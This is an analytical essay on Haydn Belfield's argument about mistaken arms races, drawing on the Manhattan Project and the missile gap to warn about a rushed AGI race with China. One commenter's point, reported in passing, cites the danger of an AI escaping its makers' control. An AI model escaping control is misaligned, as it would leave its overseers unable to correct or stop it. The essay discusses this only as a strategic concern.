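# Haydn Belfield's "Are you really in a race?": the atomic bomb, the missile gap and mistaken AI races

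## The essay's argument and what two case histories can show

*Are you really in a race?* is an essay by Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on AI and international security. It examines two American weapons programmes that grew out of fear of a rival who turned out not to be racing. These are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the build-up, from the late 1950s, of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could carry nuclear warheads. Belfield worries that people who fear advanced AI could make the same mistake and end up backing a rush to build it. He published the essay in the first half of 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and talent into the risks of AI.

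Belfield wrote the essay for his own circle. He was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose page *Haydn Belfield* lists him as the first Development Director of the Centre for Effective Altruism and includes a period in Labour politics. By January 2026, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), he was a research fellow at another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The essay is short and relies on two books, Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine*.

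The two men in the essay's subtitle each represent one of the two programmes. Leo Szilárd was a Hungarian-born physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort, and in July 1945 he organised a petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused to surrender. Ellsberg became famous in 1971 for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In the late 1950s he was a young analyst at RAND, a Californian think tank that worked for the US Air Force, where he studied how to deter a Soviet surprise attack.

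### How the argument runs

Belfield calls a crash programme with very large funding a "sprint". His benchmark is the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. He relies on this threshold in his reply to a commenter who asked whether the United States and Germany had been in a race until 1942. He answered that to some extent they had, but not in a sprint, because serious funding was missing. He gives no such figure for the missile build-up, so readers have to trust that it meets his standard.

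The argument has four steps.

1. Able and well-meaning people came to believe that a totalitarian enemy was racing towards a decisive weapon. For Szilárd and other émigrés the enemy was Hitler's Germany, where scientists had first split a heavy atom. For Ellsberg and his colleagues it was the Soviet Union, which tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October.
2. They urged a sprint and then joined it. Belfield pairs the Einstein letter with the Gaither Report of November 1957, which warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs.
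3. The enemy was not sprinting. Belfield dates the German decision against a large bomb programme to June 1942, and the Soviet decision against an early ICBM build-up to 1958.
4. The weapons therefore arrived sooner than they needed to, and in more dangerous circumstances.

Step four matters most to the essay's moral argument and has the least evidence behind it. Belfield thinks it plausible that the scientists brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade, and that the missile scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years. The first estimate depends on his judgement that spending 0.4% of GDP would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and the second depends on when the Soviet build-up began. He adds a conjecture he calls "wrenching", that international control might have had better prospects if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in 1953.

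One commenter found it hard to imagine how anyone could have argued for delay during a total war. Belfield replied that restraint was the usual choice. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all saw what a bomb would cost and did not rush to build one, and the United States did very little from 1939 to 1941. This is a good answer about the wartime decision, but it leaves open how long any of these countries would have held back after 1945.

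Belfield also suggests that mistaken races are a subset of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and arm in turn. The missile gap fits this well. In October 1961 a senior American official, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know in a speech that Washington knew their supposed lead in missiles did not exist. Belfield, following Ellsberg, thinks Khrushchev took the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days later the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion ever.

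The German case fits the essay's argument badly. In *Fear Factor*, the political scientist Charles Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states, which the standard advice is to deter, from insecure ones, where the security dilemma makes the right response less simple. Nazi Germany was clearly greedy. The harm in this case came through a third country, the Soviet Union, which Belfield says caught up within four years of the war only because its spies had got so much out of the Manhattan Project.

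### The forecast and the three lessons

Belfield fears that at some point in the next few decades, people who work on AI and its safety will perceive a "gap" in the pursuit of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work). They will think that an unsafe and misuse-prone opponent has more than a 10% chance of building AGI first, so they will back a sprint of their own at 0.4% of GDP, which he puts at about $84 billion a year. The most likely version is an American project, perhaps with close allies, that responds to a feared Chinese one. If China were not sprinting, the main result would be to bring about AGI with its safety problems unsolved.

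A commenter pointed out that people can fall into this trap even when their opponent is unlikely to misuse AI. Anyone who thinks the main danger is an AI that escapes its makers' control has reason to fear every rival, however decent. The trap is therefore easier to fall into than Belfield suggested.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a project surprisingly close to the one he had warned about, a partnership of the US government, its allies and leading companies to train the most advanced AI systems. The investment could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and one attraction he lists is a clear lead over any other project, "such as a Chinese state-run project". He still partly shares the earlier essay's worry, ranking a purely national project below both a corporate and an allied one for peacefulness because other states might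 respond to it by racing. He also offers the allied plan as a contribution to a debate he does not claim to settle. But the 2022 essay had named "USA and close allies" as a likely form of the mistake, so its warning has to depend on why a government launches such a project, not on the project's size or membership.

The first of the three lessons is to make sure you are actually in a race. Belfield wants people to be "highly confident" that a rival sprint is under way before they advocate or join one. He suggests watching for top researchers who stop publishing, and monitoring the location and use of large computing facilities, government spending, and intelligence from spies and open sources.

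The second is to be careful about secrecy. In both histories, he argues, secrecy sustained the false belief and sidelined the people who doubted it. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who quit the Manhattan Project when he learned there was no German bomb to deter, had to keep his reasons to himself, and the 1961 estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above Top Secret. When asked in the comments whether AI safety groups should therefore publish more, Belfield said he was objecting to secret sprints, in which the people recruiting you say there is a race but can't show you the evidence. He was not against secrecy as such, and he approved of AI developers who held back a full release while they checked for misuse.

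A commenter named Rohin was puzzled by the third lesson, that scientists should not give up their power too easily, because the atomic scientists seemed to have used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he was thinking of two moments. Before a sprint begins, experts shouldn't join its advocates merely because it seems inevitable, since whether it happens depends partly on them. Once they have joined, they can leave if the race proves false. He cited the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Bethe and Conant strongly opposed it in 1949, but the government overruled them and they carried on working. Ellsberg believed that only his own father, who designed factories, left the programme over it.

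Another commenter, Pablo, thought this pointed to a separate danger: people who have spent years on a project are unlikely to abandon it when the reason for it disappears. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one.

### The likeness to RAND

The essay quotes Ellsberg at length on life at RAND, and this is the part most likely to unsettle its intended readers. He recalled that nearly every department was "obsessed with solving the single problem" of a Soviet surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. The lights stayed on all night because people came and went at all hours, and at lunch they talked only about work. They felt they knew more about the coming danger than the generals, Congress or even the President, which Ellsberg called "an enlivening burden". When he gave an opinion at his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn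 told him he was absolutely wrong, and Ellsberg felt he had found a home. The pay was high, though he said he would have done the work for nothing. He and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, did not join RAND's generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it.

Belfield then asked people in effective altruism and AI safety whether this sounded familiar. He had heard colleagues say the same things about pensions and working for free, and he recognised the odd hours, blunt arguments, shortage of women and sense of having secret insight.

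The likeness is very weak evidence that AI safety people are wrong about a race. A trait is evidence of error only if it is more common in groups that are wrong than in groups that are right, and people who face a real emergency also work late and think of little else. The codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who faced a real enemy, had urgency, secrecy and a powerful sense of mission. The description also comes from only one person, who wrote it some six decades later, after he had come to regard the work as a terrible mistake.

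The essay does show, more modestly, that talent, sincerity and hard work are no guarantee against this kind of mistake. RAND's analysts had all three and were still wrong, and Belfield tells his readers flatly that they are not smarter than Einstein or von Neumann. One item on his list also identifies a mechanism behind the mistake. Ellsberg blamed his security clearances for his error, because they exposed him and his colleagues to the same secret estimates and made those estimates glamorous enough to discourage doubt. An organisation can check itself for this problem by asking how many of its members have seen independent evidence about the rival and how many are repeating one source.

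### Two cases, chosen for how they ended

A commenter whom Belfield addressed as Stefan raised the most fundamental objection. Halfway through, the essay mentions counterexamples in which a state underestimated a rival or judged it correctly, but its lessons don't take them into account. Stefan thought it would be better to survey all the relevant history and see whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

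Belfield conceded nearly all of this. He agreed that he had not defined a universe of cases, that critics could fairly accuse him of "selecting on the dependent variable" (picking cases by their outcome), and that he had relied on two books. But he wanted to give readers, especially machine learning researchers who know little history, a memorable story that might one day prompt them to ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" He was not trying to say how common mistaken races are.

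This justifies the advice to check, since one clear case is enough to show that something can happen, and checking usually takes little effort. It doesn't justify the demand for high confidence, and on that point a second critic, Christian Ruhl, had the stronger argument. Ruhl suspected hindsight bias. He argued that scepticism is not obviously the right response when nobody knows what an adversary is doing, and that one should weigh the possible outcomes, which in 1939 included a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

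How confident you should be that a rival is sprinting before you sprint too depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is sprinting, *L* the harm that your own sprint prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that your sprint does if it isn't. Sprinting is the better bet when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If the two harms are equal, the bar is 50%. A bar of 90% makes sense only if a needless sprint is nine times as bad as failing to make a needed one. If failing to make a needed sprint is nine times as bad as a needless one, the bar is 10%, the figure Belfield gives for the people he expects to go wrong. So "be highly confident" is sound advice for someone who already believes that hurried AGI is far more dangerous than a rival's AGI. We can't tell from the stories of Szilárd and Ellsberg whether that belief is true.

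Belfield accepted much of Ruhl's point. He had already written that the atomic scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", and he now called the decisions of 1939–42 and of about 1957–59 defensible. He was struck that better information, when it came, did not stop either build-up. Another commenter argued that the essay should not call the Einstein letter a tragedy if it was right when sent.

A single case can't show that someone's judgement was bad. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. He may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The standard solution is to score many such judgements together.

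Belfield's other cases are the start of a longer list, and other writers complicate some of them. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces the bomber gap to mirror-imaging, the assumption by American analysts that the Soviet Union would want the kind of bomber fleet America had. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong* credits a Pentagon official, Andrew Marshall, with baiting Moscow into its germ weapons effort, which would make that case at least partly one of deliberate deception. Belfield gives a single figure of a decade for how long Americans thought the first Soviet bomb would take, but the guesses collected in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* varied.

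| Case | What one side believed | What was so | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1950s | The Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers, nearly 800 by 1960 in one forecast | It had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and only ever built 93; the US built up to more than 2,500 bombers | Overestimate | Belfield; The Strategy Bridge |
| Soviet bioweapons, 1970s | The US was ahead and would cheat on the 1972 ban | President Nixon had announced the end of the US programme in 1969 | Overestimate | Belfield; The Wilson Quarterly |
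| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably 1953 (US agencies); in 20 years (the Manhattan Project's director, Leslie Groves); never (President Truman) | The first test came in August 1949 | Underestimate | Belfield; War on the Rocks |
| Dreadnought battleships, early 1900s | A rival was building | It was | None ("perhaps", in Belfield's word) | Belfield |

Belfield said he would like someone to find out whether over- or underestimation is more common. The closest evidence concerns the spread of nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about it. A researcher writing for Good Authority, a political science site, found that since the 1960s American intelligence had underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as it had overestimated it. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist whose work Koch describes in *Weapons grade*, found a decades-old pattern of overestimating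 nuclear threats. Iraq in 2003 is a major exception in the first account and typical in the second. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the same record, calls it uneven, with errors in both directions. Counting errors about would-be nuclear states also would not show how often one great power wrongly thinks another is racing.

A narrower class of cases, American estimates of Soviet long-range forces, seems to support Belfield better. These estimates were too high during the bomber gap and missile gap scares. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the missile gap. The estimates were too high again in the 1970s, during the debate over a supposed "window of vulnerability" to a Soviet first strike. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*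 (2008) that this window never existed.

A retrospective in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes a plausible reason for this. Analysts hedged towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary. They almost never considered that Soviet forces might be growing partly in reaction to American ones. If they were, building extra American forces risked prompting further Soviet growth, which is the security dilemma again.

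The United States did not always hedge in this way, though, since it badly underestimated the first Soviet bomb. In *The Nuclear Spies*, as Jackson summarises it in *Book Review Roundtable*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves had centralised the effort, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody had done the same. If Houghton is right, the quality of an estimate depends a good deal on who is in charge of it, and less on a general human tendency to exaggerate enemies.

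### From the Forum to the *Bulletin*

The essay was well received by its intended audience, winning a $5,000 second prize in the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which drew 341 entries that criticised or stress-tested effective altruism's ideas. The judges liked its concrete picture of how good intentions could feed an arms race, but found its suggestions vague and were unsure how far the community had already absorbed them.

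Ruhl's criticism led him and Belfield to write an article together, as he recounts in a Forum post, *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the article under the same title in July 2022. It tells the same two stories more cautiously. "Not all 'sprints' for new military technologies are mistaken," Belfield and Ruhl write, and not all mistaken ones are "suboptimal or dangerous". They tell policy makers to gather intelligence vigorously and not to be complacent. The article leaves out the essay's estimate that the bomb came a decade early, the comparison with RAND, and the lesson about scientists' power, which would have been odd advice for the people who run the programmes.

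The word "suboptimal" comes from Glaser's 2004 article *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* Glaser asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. Arming is rational if the state's circumstances call for it, even where it raises the risk of war, and suboptimal if it suits them badly. This is a better test than Belfield's original one because it separates whether a state is right about its rival from whether it chooses well, which the essay did not distinguish. A state can be wrong about its rival and still have made the best choice given what it knew. It can also be right that the rival is sprinting and harm itself by sprinting too, if a treaty or a better defence would have left it safer.

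The atomic scientists initially do well on this test. Belfield and Ruhl write that, given how little intelligence there was about the German programme, the scientists were "surely right" to advocate and lead the sprint in 1942, a firmer judgement than the essay's "arguably". The remaining charge against the Manhattan Project depends on when its leaders could have learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and on what they did once they knew.

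## The German bomb: what the record shows

In Belfield's timeline, Einstein and Szilárd call for a Manhattan Project in August 1939, but they asked for much less. According to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), Szilárd and his fellow physicists Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner first went to Einstein because they wanted to keep uranium ore from the Belgian Congo out of German hands and he knew the Queen of Belgium. In his letter, Einstein (1939) warned of a new kind of bomb, but the help he proposed was modest: someone with contacts among private donors might raise money from them, and perhaps get industrial laboratories to cooperate.

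Einstein's letter had little effect. Roosevelt received it in October 1939 and appointed a Uranium Committee, which approved $6,000 for graphite and uranium. Official scepticism then held research back for two years, according to *Einstein to Roosevelt, August 2, 1939* (2015). The effective push came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in a few days that a bomb was feasible with almost pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily. As Belfield himself told a commenter, an Australian scientist crossed the Atlantic in 1941, persuaded his American colleagues and promised them all of Britain's research. So Belfield's alternative title, "The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report", overstates the letter's effect.

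### Was there a mistake to make in 1941?

Most of the dates below come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), which uses the Manhattan Project's costs and timetable to assess what Germany could have built.

| When | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1939 | The army takes over uranium research | Roosevelt receives Einstein's letter |
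| October 1941 | Army research continues | Roosevelt approves an atomic programme |
| December 1941 | Research must now produce results in time for the war | |
| February 1942 | The army reviews the project, which it is giving up to a civilian research council | |
| June 1942 | Albert Speer, the armaments minister, concludes that a bomb is futile | |
| August 1942 | | The Manhattan Project formally begins |
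| February 1943 | | Work starts on the great factories |
| Mid-1944 | | The workforce peaks at about 125,000 |

When Roosevelt gave his approval, Germany had not yet decided against the bomb, so he could not have missed such a decision. The German army had been in charge of the country's project for two years and had used its power to get physicists out of military service, as Literary Hub describes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. German and American reactor experiments stayed roughly level until mid-1942, when groups in Leipzig and Chicago each built an assembly that multiplied neutrons.

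In 1941 it was reasonable to think that Germany might try to build a bomb, but Germany was never racing to build one. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. They put spending on the uranium project at about 10 million marks for the whole war, against $2 billion for the Manhattan Project. They also estimate that a mark burdened the German economy about as much as a dollar burdened the American one, which makes the American effort around 200 times as large. Nearly all of the American money was spent after June 1942. Belfield's charge of a mistaken race is therefore weak as a criticism of the 1941 decision, but much stronger as a criticism of the spending in 1943 and 1944.

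Belfield's timeline also says that Hitler decided against the bomb in June 1942, which makes the German choice sound more clear-cut than it was. In their February report, the army's staff listed an explosive as the third of three possible future tasks and said they could not yet judge its prospects. Nobody had given the leadership a detailed plan to accept or reject.

Historians still argue about how hard the scientists tried, though nobody in the dispute believes there was a crash programme. Mark Walker, the leading authority, holds that the Nazi state did not try, in the sense of building the necessary industry, but that the physicists did, in the sense of doing all they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. They find no German work on the fast-neutron fission of uranium-235 that makes a bomb explode, and no attempt by Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist,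 to calculate how much uranium a bomb would need. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, thinks the Germans knew more than this, since the army estimated in 1942 that 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, which was about right.

In a more flattering account, the German physicists secretly slowed their work to keep the bomb from Hitler. Jeremy Stone accepted this account in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), relying on a book by Thomas Powers. Wellerstein replies that there is no proof of it, that the scientists were working quite hard, and that very few historians believe it.

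### Why Germany held back

Belfield gives three reasons why Germany decided not to build a bomb: it would have come too late, it would have used resources needed elsewhere in the war, and Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

The evidence for the first is very good. The order of December 1941 judged all research by how long it would take, and Speer's advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years. Their estimate was sound, since the Americans took three years from the formal start of their project, after three years of groundwork. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany would have needed to begin by about the middle of 1940 to have even a small chance of a few bombs in 1944.

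The argument from resources is right about a uranium bomb. By the end of the war the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were using nearly 1% of American electricity, equal to about 3% of Germany's much smaller output. Similar plants in Germany would also have been an enormous target for bombers. A plutonium bomb, with material made in reactors and then separated chemically, would have been cheaper, and Popp and colleagues think Germany could possibly have afforded a few. Germany could pay for one huge weapons programme, and its leaders chose the V-2 rocket, which cost 2 billion marks and which Speer backed only after he had given up on the bomb. Some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers worked on the rocket, and a third of them died.

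The story about the atmosphere has much weaker support. It comes from the memoirs Speer published in 1969, and neither Popp and colleagues nor Wellerstein includes it among their explanations. Heisenberg may well have failed to give Speer a firm answer, since he had done so little work on bomb physics, but that does not show that his answer affected the decision.

Wellerstein offers another reason, which complicates Belfield's argument. The Germans did not fear an Allied bomb as the Allies feared a German one. Popp and colleagues add that German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the American factories were. Belfield blames secrecy for prolonging the false race on the American side, with some justification. But it may also have prevented a real race, because knowing about Oak Ridge would have given the German government the motive it lacked.

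### What the Allies knew, and when

Belfield suggests watching, among other signs, for a rival's top researchers to stop publishing. This test would have given the right answer during the war. American physicists published their last wartime article on fission in June 1940. German physicists, including Heisenberg, published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Soviet scientists concluded from Heisenberg's book on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb.

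A few people on the Allied side drew similar conclusions. Peierls read the German journals from the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, later exposed as a Soviet spy, reported that the latest papers touching on bomb work mostly dealt with minor matters. But Fuchs had suggested, probably in late 1941, that one German paper might have been published to deceive, and Robert Oppenheimer raised the same possibility about another in March 1944. Popp and colleagues accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated the journals as proof.

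According to a history of the war that Stone quotes, the British were convinced by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, and the Americans by the summer of 1944. Stone speculates that Britain might have stopped the whole project in 1943 by insisting on this, but had no interest in talking its ally out of a weapon that could win the war. He also says the Americans did not accept what British scientists did tell them.

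*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how American scientists began gathering atomic intelligence through their own contacts in 1942 and got nothing usable. General Groves took over in the summer of 1943. His Alsos mission followed the advancing armies into Europe to look for laboratories, papers and physicists. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. He based this conclusion on captured papers he read in Strasbourg, according to Big Think.

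Preston (2017) puts the end of Allied uncertainty much later, shortly before Germany surrendered in May 1945. The difference depends partly on what counts as knowing, since Alsos captured the last German sites and scientists only at the end of the war. The museum's summary quotes Wellerstein, who has written a separate article on when the Allies knew, as saying that both the knowledge and the shift in the project's purpose, from deterring Germany to striking Japan, came gradually.

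### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat described his resignation in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which the museum excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined the project to deter a Nazi bomb. In March 1944, at dinner with James Chadwick, the head of the British team, he heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this betrayed an ally whose soldiers were dying by the thousand every day. A German bomb also seemed very unlikely to him, because he saw how long the Americans were taking even with all their resources. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to go home.

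The security officers responded with a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying and of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dates were invented, and the chief of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He left on Christmas Eve. The official excuse was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

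Belfield quotes Ellsberg's version, in which the authorities silenced Rotblat by threatening to deport him. A writer in The New York Review of Books who had corresponded with Rotblat says they threatened to arrest him. Rotblat mentions neither threat in his own account, although he admits that meeting someone in Santa Fe had broken a security rule and made him vulnerable. In all three versions he left under orders to hide his reason, which is what Belfield's point about secrecy depends on.

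In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat said that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. He also said his colleagues did not have this information. His interviewer, the historian Martin Sherwin, was surprised by the date, which is earlier than the Strasbourg discovery. Rotblat was sure of it, though he was speaking 45 years later. The commenter Pablo's claim that Rotblat acted on information available to every scientist at Los Alamos is only partly right. The other scientists could see that Germany was losing and that the bomb was slow to build, but fewer of them could have known that there was no German project to beat.

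Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would prove correct. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Richard Feynman admitted late in life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

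This is the danger of over-investment that Pablo had in mind, and Belfield offered biological weapons as a parallel. The Soviet programme created a military and industrial lobby that influenced whether leaders thought the programme was needed. Nixon had closed the American programme, so no such lobby could grow there. In a blunter example from March 1945, Groves told the undersecretary of war that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go on. He said that stopping would badly damage the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

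Groves's superiors also had other aims by then. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project already favoured a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from an unexploded bomb. Many of the scientists joined because they feared Germany, but that fear explains less and less of what the government did as the war went on.

### A reason to start and a reason to stop

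Ruhl objected that Belfield's criticism relied on hindsight. In response, Belfield focused less on the decision to start the work and more on the years 1942–44, when better information might have stopped it.

An illustrative calculation shows how both men can be right. Suppose a needless American sprint does 10 units of harm by bringing nuclear weapons into the world early, and a sprint prevents 190 units of harm if Germany is building a bomb. By the rule given earlier, sprinting is worthwhile if the chance that Germany is sprinting is above 10/(10 + 190), or 5%.

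- In 1941 the chance looks like 10%. Holding back has an expected cost of 0.10 × 190 = 19, and sprinting has an expected cost of 0.90 × 10 = 9, so it is better to start.
- By the end of 1944 the chance looks like 1%. Holding back now costs 1.9 and carrying on costs 9.9, so it is better to stop.

The money already spent doesn't affect the second calculation, because most of the harm from an early bomb could still be avoided. The result depends heavily on the size of the feared disaster. If the sprint would prevent 1,990 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and even a 1% chance justifies carrying on. Ruhl's argument can therefore excuse nearly any sprint if the rival is frightening enough.

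The sprint could have prevented only so much harm. On the timetable Popp and colleagues use, Germany needed its bombs in 1944 to change the course of the war. The Americans first tested a bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered. If the fear of a German bomb had been correct, the Americans would probably have lost the race, though they might have shortened the German monopoly.

The best chance to stop came in 1943. In November 1943, about 5,300 construction workers were living at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state. By the following July, the camp held 45,000 people. If American leaders had given the British view proper weight in 1943, they could have reconsidered before most of the site was built. By the time they received the Strasbourg papers in late 1944, the project was nearly finished and the war with Japan was another reason to complete it. Whether the bomb was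 needed to end that war is a separate dispute. Byers quotes the official US Strategic Bombing Survey, which concluded in 1946 that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without it.

### What power the scientists had

The record from the project's Chicago laboratory does not support Belfield's claim, made in his answer to Rohin, that in 1945 the scientists gave way too easily over how and when to use the bomb. Szilárd wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 and got Einstein to request a meeting, but Roosevelt died with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilárd then took his case to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage. In June Szilárd, James Franck and five colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. Within days, four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised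 the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In July Szilárd and about 70 others signed his petition, which never reached Truman. It asked him to make the decision personally and warned that if rival powers had such weapons, every city would be in danger of sudden annihilation.

These people had very little power left to give up once the factories were running, and the scientists the government listened to disagreed with them. Rohin's view that the scientists used their power effectively fits the period up to 1941, when a short memorandum and one persuasive visitor could still change what a government did. Belfield's other suggestion, that scientists can threaten to leave, was never properly tested, since the one man who left could not tell anyone why.

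### The regrets

Belfield's summary says that Einstein described his involvement as the greatest mistake of his life. The notes to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) repeat the phrase. It comes from the chemist Linus Pauling, who wrote it down after a visit in 1954. Pauling also recorded Einstein's justification for signing, the danger that the Germans would build a bomb. Einstein's other well-known remark, that he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail, comes from *Newsweek* in 1947. Some writers have him saying it to Roosevelt, who had died two years earlier. In both remarks Einstein regrets the result but does not call his 1939 judgement unreasonable, so they support Ruhl at least as much as Belfield.

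In December 1942, after the first chain reaction, Szilárd told Enrico Fermi that the day would go down as a black one in human history. He was afraid of what they had made, but he kept working on it. In a 1960 interview he objected to using the bomb when the United States could have negotiated with Japan, which is different from regretting the race with Germany. Wellerstein attributes Szilárd's opposition in 1945 to a change in the project's goals and warns against reading it as a change of heart. Even Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently if the same situation arose.

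### Did the bomb come a decade early?

Wellerstein's history somewhat supports Belfield's estimate. Wellerstein regards the American decision to build the bomb as the anomaly that needs explaining, and notes that no country since has gone from deciding to build a bomb to having one as quickly. A delay of a few months would have left the United States without a bomb to use in the war. The Soviet Union had only a modest programme until Hiroshima, after which Stalin demanded a bomb in the shortest possible time. Without an American bomb, the Soviet one would probably have come later.

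But Belfield's estimate assumes a wartime price, and a peacetime programme need not have cost so much. The Manhattan Project was expensive because the Americans pursued several methods at once and in a hurry. Hanford and Los Alamos, which produced the plutonium bomb, had together cost about $464 million by the end of 1945, less than a quarter of the total. Governments also wanted reactors for other purposes. The German navy was interested in them for submarines, and any uranium reactor produces plutonium as it runs.

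A delay of several years therefore seems likely, and a decade is near the long end of the plausible range. Belfield's conjecture about international control after Stalin's death depends on a delay of nearly eight years.

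## The missile gap: what the declassified estimates show

In the late 1950s, the United States feared a missile gap because it depended for nuclear retaliation on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew from a small number of known bases. Soviet bombers would take hours to reach these bases, but a missile would take about half an hour. A Soviet government with enough missiles might destroy most of the force on the ground, or get its way by threatening to. *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a briefing for the president, put the number of targets at only about 40, including missile bases and key air defences.

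An attacker would need far more than 40 missiles to destroy 40 bases, because early missiles were unreliable and inaccurate. If each missile had a 30% chance of destroying its target, nine missiles would leave a base with a 4% chance of surviving (0.7⁹), so 40 bases would take 360 missiles. If the chance were 50%, five missiles per base would leave a 3% chance of survival, and the total would fall to 200. These figures are illustrative, but the official estimates also varied with assumptions about missile performance. In February 1960, the US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers for a very high assurance of crippling the bomber bases. Air Force intelligence, which believed the Soviet missile was better than the other agencies did, thought about 185 could do much of that damage.

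Those figures come from a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' formal joint judgement, with dissents recorded in footnotes. The NIEs on Soviet missiles are now largely declassified, so readers can check Belfield's account against what officials were told at the time.

### From Sputnik to the forecasts

The Gaither panel began work in the spring of 1957, before the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik. The government had asked it mainly to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. In its report, excerpted in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Gaither Report* (1957), the panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union "may be able" to launch an ICBM attack against which Strategic Air Command (SAC) would be almost completely vulnerable under existing programmes. This was chiefly a warning about exposed bombers, and the remedies included better warning and faster take-off,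 though Belfield's timeline describes the report as claiming a missile gap. The panel was less careful about Soviet aims. It put the burden of proof on anyone who doubted that they were expansionist, saying it had found no evidence "to refute the conclusion" (full text in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, 1976).

A month later, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the agencies judged that the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" effort. They expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 missiles about a year after that, and 500 after two or three years.

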